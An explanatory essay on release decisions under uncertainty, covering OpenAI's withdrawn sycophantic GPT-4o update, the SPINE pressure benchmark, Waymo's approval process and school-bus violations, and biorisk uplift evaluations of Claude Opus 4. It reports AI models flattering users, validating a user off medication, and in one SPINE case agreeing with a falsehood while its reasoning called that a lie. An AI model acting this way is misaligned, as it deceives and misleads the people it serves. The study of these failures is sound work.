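Someone who thinks a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay should release a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are below 1 to 100, a probability of just under 1%. If L is how many times worse the wrongful release is, the evidence must bring the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result from a dangerous model divided by its probability from a safe one, below 1/L divided by the odds before the test. With even odds and L = 100, that threshold is 0.01. A developer relying only on a benchmark in which no prompt led to harm would need 915 independent prompts if a dangerous model did harm once in 100 prompts and a safe model half as often. If the dangerous model did harm once in 10,000 prompts, and the safe model again half as often, the developer would need 92,097.

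If the starting odds are 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%, the same developer needs a ratio below 0.2. The table applies that standard to each result from the earlier examples separately, because the ratios can be multiplied only if the sources are independent.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Odds of danger afterwards | Release at L = 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sheet on 520 prompts, harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 | 0.77 | 1 to 26 | No |
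| Null uplift study, 50% power | 0.53 | 1 to 38 | No |
| Quiet month, five expected events, one in five caught | 0.37 | 1 to 54 | No |
| One failed campaign, q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10% | 0.11 | 1 to 180 | Yes |
| Null uplift study, 90% power | 0.11 | 1 to 190 | Yes |

The test doesn't determine L or the starting odds. If a developer judges a catastrophe to be a million times as bad as a delay, the odds must fall from 1:20 to 1:1,000,000. With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that would take about 216,000 clean, independent prompts. The rule also assumes a choice between full release and none. Releasing to a small group of vetted users reduces the harm if the decision is wrong, which lowers L without changing the test results. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about the decision. At odds of 1:38, someone who sets L at 10 should release the system, and someone who sets it at 100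 should hold it back.

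## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The following Monday it began withdrawing the update, which had made the chatbot sycophantic: it agreed with users and flattered them to excess. The chatbot also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

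In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

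### Four checks and a decision

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat. The safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. OpenAI reserves red-teaming and catastrophic-risk testing for frontier models and risky new products, and its account of this update doesn't mention either kind of testing.

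OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version while the rest kept the old one. It compares the two groups on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that several candidate versions reached this stage. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and came back to it most often each day.

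The only warning came from the staff who talk to each new model before launch, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a company can test for flattery but not for a feeling that something is off.

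OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good scores. It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a café for soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Others posted more worrying exchanges. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI was concerned enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The full rollback started on Monday and took about 24 hours.

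Monitoring caught the update's excessive flattery within days, but only because it was glaring and users were complaining in public. In March, people had already been emailing OpenAI's leaders about extraordinary conversations in which, they said, ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation at the time, and had not begun searching conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. The company kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

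### Why two good results added so little

None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so a flattering model could pass them about as easily as a balanced one. This puts the likelihood ratio for a pass close to 1. OpenAI had reason to test for sycophancy, since its published rules for model behaviour prohibited it. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

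The A/B test had a worse defect. It measured approval, which sycophancy raises. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks, so a good score on those clicks partly confirmed that the training had worked. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Both the new reward and the A/B test relied on such ratings.

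Experiments published since then support this explanation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher than the other group did, and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, according to the 2025 preprint. Both groups were equally likely to call the model objective or fair, so a survey asking users whether the chatbot was biased might also have missed the problem.

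The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery, because the researchers had told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a fairer test, in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and then chose one to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other chatbots to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

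Suppose, for illustration, that one update in ten is badly sycophantic. Sycophantic and sound updates pass the offline evaluations equally often, but users in A/B tests prefer the new version for 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones. The likelihood ratio for passing both is 1 × 0.80/0.60, or about 1.33, which raises the probability that the update is sycophantic from 10% to about 13%. The results were encouraging about qualities such as coding ability and popularity, but together they were weak evidence of sycophancy. Further measures of approval would have made OpenAI more confident without making the update any safer.

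### What OpenAI changed, and what later tests found

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measurement or a qualitative signal. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that nobody outside the company had verified the changes. OpenAI had not disclosed the scores a model needed for release or who had approved the April update.

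OpenAI did measure sycophancy before its next major launch. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that on an offline sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, and the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.040. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This was a much better use of an A/B test than in April, because the company examined what the model had written as well as whether people liked it.

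OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which leaves some doubt about the improvement. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the scoring method detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch, makes this objection, though it accepts that subtler sycophancy was a large improvement in the short term. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added an evaluation of emotional reliance to the company's baseline safety tests.

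Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Sycophancy scores from 2026 depend heavily on how researchers apply pressure. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes short tests in which, for example, a user pushes back against a correct answer. Of 24 combinations of model, test and prompting method, 22 produced no sycophantic answers. The paper attributes this to saturation, but the sample was also small. The 720 answers amount to 30 per combination, and even if all 30 were independent, finding no sycophantic answers would be compatible with a rate as high as 9.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at or near zero on these tests, but it went along with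 the user's framing in five of ten stories about personal disputes in which Reddit readers had judged the storyteller to be in the wrong.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied much more pressure. A language model played a confident, mistaken user who was never persuaded and answered each reply with a new argument, for up to 25 turns. One hundred questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 asked for advice on the basis of a stereotype. *SPINE* counted a collapse only when the tested model stated the false claim or stereotype as generally true in its own voice.

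| Model | False claims: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotypes: collapsed within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

GPT-5.6 Terra endorsed a stereotype in a fifth of the longer conversations, but a five-turn test would have found no such cases. Many of the failures occurred even though the model could produce the correct answer. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the correct explanation until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user even though its written reasoning said that agreeing would be a lie.

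These rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users meet sycophancy, since few people argue with a chatbot for 25 turns. They also include the 2% to 8% of false-claim questions on which a model never gave the correct position. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of the models tested and also the judge, although its verdicts matched those of a human annotator in 88% of a sample of 100. GPT-4o was not tested, so the results do not show whether chatbots have improved since April 2025. They do point to a possible gap in OpenAI's offline test for GPT-5, which used a fixed set of messages, because Tang and colleagues found that scripted pressure produced far fewer collapses than a simulated user who responded to what the model had just said.

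### When a tester's unease should delay a release

It may not have been obvious at the time that OpenAI should trust its testers. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, says the biggest miss was putting the metrics above the vibe checks. Lambert is more sympathetic to the company. He writes that new models often feel odd and that it can be hard to tell what, if anything, is wrong. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and says the update may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

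The testers' unease is stronger evidence of a problem if they rarely feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, but OpenAI has published no record of how often they do. Suppose they object to 60% of sycophantic updates and 30% of sound ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the 13% probability from the earlier example to about 23%. If they instead object to 55% of sound updates, the probability rises only to 14%.

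Neither figure is high enough to justify scrapping an update, but the higher one can justify a week's delay. If releasing a sycophantic update is five times as bad as holding back a sound one for a week, OpenAI should wait whenever the probability of sycophancy is above about 17%. Scrapping a sound update is much worse than delaying it for a week. If it is as bad as releasing a sycophantic one, the probability would have to exceed 50% to justify scrapping the update. If releasing a sycophantic update is ten times as bad as a week's delay, the threshold for waiting falls to about 9%. OpenAI should then have waited even without the testers' feedback, because the lack of any sycophancy test left the probability above that threshold.

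A delay helps only if the company uses it to find out whether the testers are right. Their unease is therefore a better reason to wait when they can name the behaviour that bothers them, when several of them notice it independently, and when no existing evaluation covers it. In April 2025 no existing evaluation covered the behaviour, and if the employees' account of the Slack channel is accurate, several testers had probably noticed it independently and could name it. Waiting would also have caused little disruption, since people could have kept using the previous version.

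The test could have been small. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same few hundred messages from users who were wrong or planning something foolish, and had people compare the answers without knowing which version wrote them. That number would usually be enough to detect a rise from 10% to 20% in how often the model endorsed the user, as in the earlier example of an uplift study. Because the March version was already sycophantic, OpenAI would also have needed a fixed limit on how often any version could endorse such users. Otherwise, the new version could have passed by being no worse than the one it replaced.

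## How driverless taxis are approved before their crash record exists

A few hundred test messages might have exposed GPT-4o's flattery before release. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had no test that small for deaths, the outcome people care about most. Human drivers kill someone so rarely per mile that Waymo could not have shown before launch that its cars would do so less often. It put them on the road based on other evidence, and they have since driven enough miles for their rates of most kinds of crash to be compared with those of human drivers.

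### Why test drives could not settle the question

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles a demonstration would take. In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If R is the chance that a human driver covers one mile without a death, the reasoning behind the rule of three gives the number of death-free miles, n, needed to show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier:

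Rⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

With R = 1 − 0.0000000109, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the driving, the same standard would require about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take longer still. It would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so comparing injury rates takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that driverless cars were safe, and that regulators should write rules that could change as evidence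 came in.

The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, a point Lorenzo Strigini makes in a mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo keeps changing its software, so miles driven by an old version are good evidence about a new one only if the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour.

### What Waymo uses instead

Before release, Waymo relies on hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving on public roads. In a hazard analysis, engineers list the ways a part or a manoeuvre could go wrong, estimate how likely each is and how much harm it could plausibly do, and add protections where the risk exceeds a target. They can cover failures that have never happened, but only those that somebody thought of.

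Simulation lets engineers replay rare events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. People had caused all of these crashes, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of crash that the software might cause. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of a sober driver who is already looking at the danger, which is a harder standard than the average motorist.

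Supervised road driving tests the car in real traffic, with a trained operator ready to take over. When an operator intervenes, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of supervised driving, enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. Anyone using those differences to draw conclusions about deaths has to assume that a car with fewer minor collisions will also have fewer fatal ones.

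### The twelve criteria and the people who sign off

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo turns this evidence into a decision. All nine authors work at Waymo. Waymo's review uses twelve criteria, each applying to one or more of three layers: architecture (the vehicle, sensors and computers), behaviour (how the car drives) and operations (riders, remote staff and maintenance).

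| Criterion | What the review looks at | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | All three |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Architecture |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the check attached to each written requirement | All three |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver | Behaviour |
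| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Behaviour |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Behaviour |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios, and violations per mile or per encounter for priority rules | Behaviour |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Behaviour |
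| High-severity assessment | Situations that could cause grave injuries, and how often new ones turn up | Behaviour |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly do | Architecture, behaviour |
| Risk management | Approval and deadlines for risks that remain above "very low" | All three |
| Field safety | New hazards in service, and whether to suspend some or all of it | All three |

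Some of these criteria measure how well the car performs, and others, such as system safety and risk management, mainly check that staff have done the necessary work. Waymo sets the targets before each round of evaluation but does not publish them in the paper. The evidence for a new version includes road data from earlier versions whose driving is still relevant.

Three groups inside the company share the decision. For each test method, an expert proposes targets and writes a report on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board approves the targets and the release, and is accountable for the result. Another team in the company maintains the safety case, the structured argument that the whole process works, and an internal reviewer checks that team for bias.

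A release can go ahead even if it misses one target. The board uses its judgement to weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion formally outranks the others. It can respond to a weakness by excluding fog or a particular kind of road from the approval, capping the fleet's mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city the company knows less well. Favarò and colleagues add that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past, and another restricted a deployment already under way. This flexibility is sensible because the evidence is so varied. But without knowing the targets, outsiders cannot tell whether the board is excusing a minor shortfall or letting a good average outweigh a serious fault.

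### How a staged release produces evidence

Waymo also enters new cities in steps. Its cars first drive with a specialist on board, then carry only employees without a specialist, and finally carry the public. In Houston, Waymo took riders from a waiting list in February 2026 and opened the service to everyone in August. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that monitoring at this point shows whether the cars perform as assumed at approval.

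Even a small stage can provide useful evidence about injuries. Suppose a new version either matches Waymo's fleet so far, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or only matches human drivers in the same places, with 3.77. Over 5 million miles, we would expect about three injury crashes in the first case and 19 in the second. If three happened, the odds that the new version was only as good as human drivers would fall by a factor of about 30,000.

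The same 5 million miles would provide almost no evidence about the death rate. A car five times as deadly as the average American driver would have a 76% chance of completing them without killing anyone. The mileage cap matters because it limits how much harm a bad version can do before the company finds out. The early miles must also resemble the later ones, and they may not if a company starts on its easiest streets.

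### The crash record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. This is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. Waymo had driven nearly a fifth of those miles in the previous three months.

Waymo's comparison uses the crash reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, requires from driverless operators. The human figures come from police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, and counts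 a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved was injured.

| Crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94% to 98% |
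| Injury, pedestrian involved | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury, motorcyclist involved | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36% to 58% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. Waymo shows its intervals only in charts, so the table's intervals are calculated from the counts using the exact Poisson method, treating the human rate as known. The smallest reduction is for rear-end crashes, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind.

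The reduction in injury crashes has been stable. It was 80% in a study of the first 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an October preprint on automated driving systems (ADS). For serious crashes, Waymo reported a 92% reduction at 170 million miles and 94% at 220.6 million. Both updates imply three serious crashes, so the latest 50.7 million miles apparently added none, while human drivers would have had about eight. That count could still rise, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks it "unknown" until one arrives. If the total doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90%.

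### Objections to the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones, but a rough check suggests that this choice does not explain why its cars have fewer serious crashes. Critics can reasonably question the choice. The company replies that this is the traffic its cars join, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol plays a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. If we removed the total of those shares, 53.5%, from the 58 expected serious crashes, 27 would remain, and Waymo's three would still be 89% fewer. Older cars do not explain much of the difference either. In a study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo's injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people in recent models.

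The range of roads is a more serious limit, because Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand (Quartz, 2026). Leaving freeways out of the human figures makes the comparison fairer, but the result then provides no evidence about freeways, and none of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Its percentage reductions in crashes may not hold in a new city even if the cars drive equally well there. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix comparison and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates in the five cities range only from 0.52 to 0.86. A city with safer human drivers would therefore show a smaller reduction.

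Waymo's own researchers produced the comparison, but they have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the crash lists and mileage and repeat the calculations. Leaving out the correction for unreported human crashes, for example, shrinks the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 74%. These checks still depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage, across all the operators that report to NHTSA. Its results agree with Waymo's finding of especially large reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. The method cannot show how often driverless cars crash, so it supports only part of the claim.

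Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected over its 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not list deaths separately, though its three serious crashes would include any fatal ones. Even with no deaths, this distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95% confidence, and that calculation would treat all versions of the software as one. The strong evidence that Waymo prevents serious injuries makes it reasonable to infer that it also prevents deaths, but the death count cannot yet confirm this.

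### The stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had driven past such buses. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Waymo told the regulator it had finished installing a software fix on 17 November. Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

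The violations continued. Austin's school district had already written on 20 November that five incidents that month had followed Waymo's software updates. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times until the company could ensure that they obeyed the law. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the district later said Waymo had refused. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, cameras on Austin's buses had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry.

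On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

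A recall query does not mean that NHTSA has found the fix failed. The later incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but it may still have made violations rarer. The period after the fix was much longer than the one before it, and Waymo's mileage was growing quickly. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

Waymo's months without a citation are also hard to interpret. Austin had recorded between four and five violations a month, so if nothing had changed, there might have been about 25 more in the roughly six school months from March to early November. If police issued a citation for every violation, the absence of citations would be very strong evidence of improvement. If they cited only one violation in 20, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.29, using the earlier formula for silence from monitoring. The recordings from the buses would be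 better evidence than the citations.

### How both records can be true

Waymo says that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash table. The company also says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. At 2,000 a week, the 32 violations that the two districts had recorded by January would be fewer than one in a thousand encounters, although the true rate could be higher because other districts may have missed some. If one violation in a thousand injured a child, the chance of at least one injury in 32 violations would be about 3%, so the lack of collisions is very weak evidence that the fault was harmless.

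Waymo has said it is confident that it does better around school buses than human drivers. In one Austin incident, the NTSB's preliminary findings show that a Waymo and five other vehicles illegally passed the same stopped bus. But Waymo's statement did not include a violation rate for either its cars or human drivers. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault may also recur in every car with the same software in similar conditions.

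Video revealed the violations. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA opened its first inquiry after footage from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped bus. Cameras on Austin's buses recorded 23 of the 32 violations that the two districts had counted by January. Waymo's approval criteria cover traffic rules, including targets for violations per encounter, but the company has not published a target or a test score for school buses, so we cannot tell whether its tests missed the problem or the board saw it and accepted the risk. The recall concerned cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on, so a test that checked only whether the car stopped could have missed the problem.

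Testing the driving software alone would also have missed a remote assistant's error on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it asked the assistant, who was in Michigan, whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The violation was at least partly an operational failure, and a software update might not have prevented it.

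It is similarly hard to choose the right comparison for a collision in Santa Monica on 23 January. A child ran into the road near her school, and a Waymo braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Waymo estimates, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. This is good evidence about how the car brakes, but it does not settle whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school at drop-off time, which NHTSA is investigating among other things.

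The crash record is a strong reason to keep Waymo's taxis on the road, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo should have agreed to Austin's narrower request to stop service near schools for a few hours a day. That would have disrupted much less service than withdrawing the fleet, and Waymo's own guidelines allow a partial suspension. The best argument against it is that some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who have more crashes involving pedestrians. That argument would be stronger if Waymo published how often its cars and human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. Until then, or until the bus cameras showed that the fix had worked, a temporary halt around schools was the better choice.

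## Whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology

Footage from school bus cameras can show whether Waymo's software fix worked, but AI developers cannot wait for a similar record of biological attacks, because one successful attack could kill a great many people. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to treat a new model as able to help people with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. If so, the company would release it with stronger safeguards. Both companies have separate, higher thresholds for models that could help experts or help create novel weapons.

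### A test of practical virology

In 2025, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers the practical knowledge virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of them require images. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. The experts who set the human baseline had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except LLMs and help from colleagues.

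These experts averaged 22.1%. The scoring is strict, so someone who judges each of five statements correctly three times in four would get only 24% of the questions right (0.75⁵). In SecureBio's original study, the best model outscored 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities.

A high VCT score is good evidence that a model can answer a well-posed question from an expert. The test doesn't measure whether a novice would notice the problem, describe it properly and carry out the advice by hand. By May 2025 it had also stopped being useful as a warning threshold. Anthropic had set the threshold at the experts' average score, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had already released with ordinary safeguards, scored above it.

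### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's strongest safeguards at the time, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain or make, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They included better protection against theft of the model's weights, and separate models, called classifiers, that read prompts and answers and blocked a narrow range of dangerous content.

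The most direct evidence came from a plan-writing trial in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet-only group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (an uplift of 1.70 times), and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% (an uplift of 2.53 times). Every participant made at least one critical error.

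Anthropic's analysis of the threat considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less an acceptable risk, and 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below the lower figure, but the company said the result was too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The small size of the trial supports that caution. Anthropic reports the scores as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If those are standard deviations among ten people per group, which is a generous reading, a rough 95% interval for the uplift is 1.8 to 3.6. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives 1.2 to 2.4, all below 2.8, and Anthropic released that model with ordinary safeguards.

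The other tests of Opus 4 did not agree with one another.

| Test | Anthropic's warning line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Cleared below 50%; threshold reached above 80% | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| VCT | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
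| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
| Red-teaming by biosecurity specialists | None fixed in advance | Substantially more risk in some areas, with critical errors remaining |

Opus 4 scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions, although Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. Opus 4 did much better on the long tasks. A company could have cited the weapons questions and the critical errors to argue that the model had not been proven dangerous, or the long tasks and the red team's findings to argue that it had not been proven safe.

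Anthropic required proof of safety, and most of its tests were what it calls rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model falls below a threshold. Showing that a model has crossed one takes harder tests, usually with human participants. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards and might remove them if further work showed that it did not. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky".

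Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether the evaluations supported Anthropic's decision to use stronger protections. The evaluations were only part of the reason for that decision. Anthropic had already planned, after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established a need for them. It wanted them working before they became necessary, and it expected the first version to need improvement. Anthropic found no reason in the test results to change that plan.

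### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse websites and run programs for a user. The company rated it "High" for biological and chemical risk, the rating for models that can give a novice meaningful help towards causing severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and chose the rating as a precaution.

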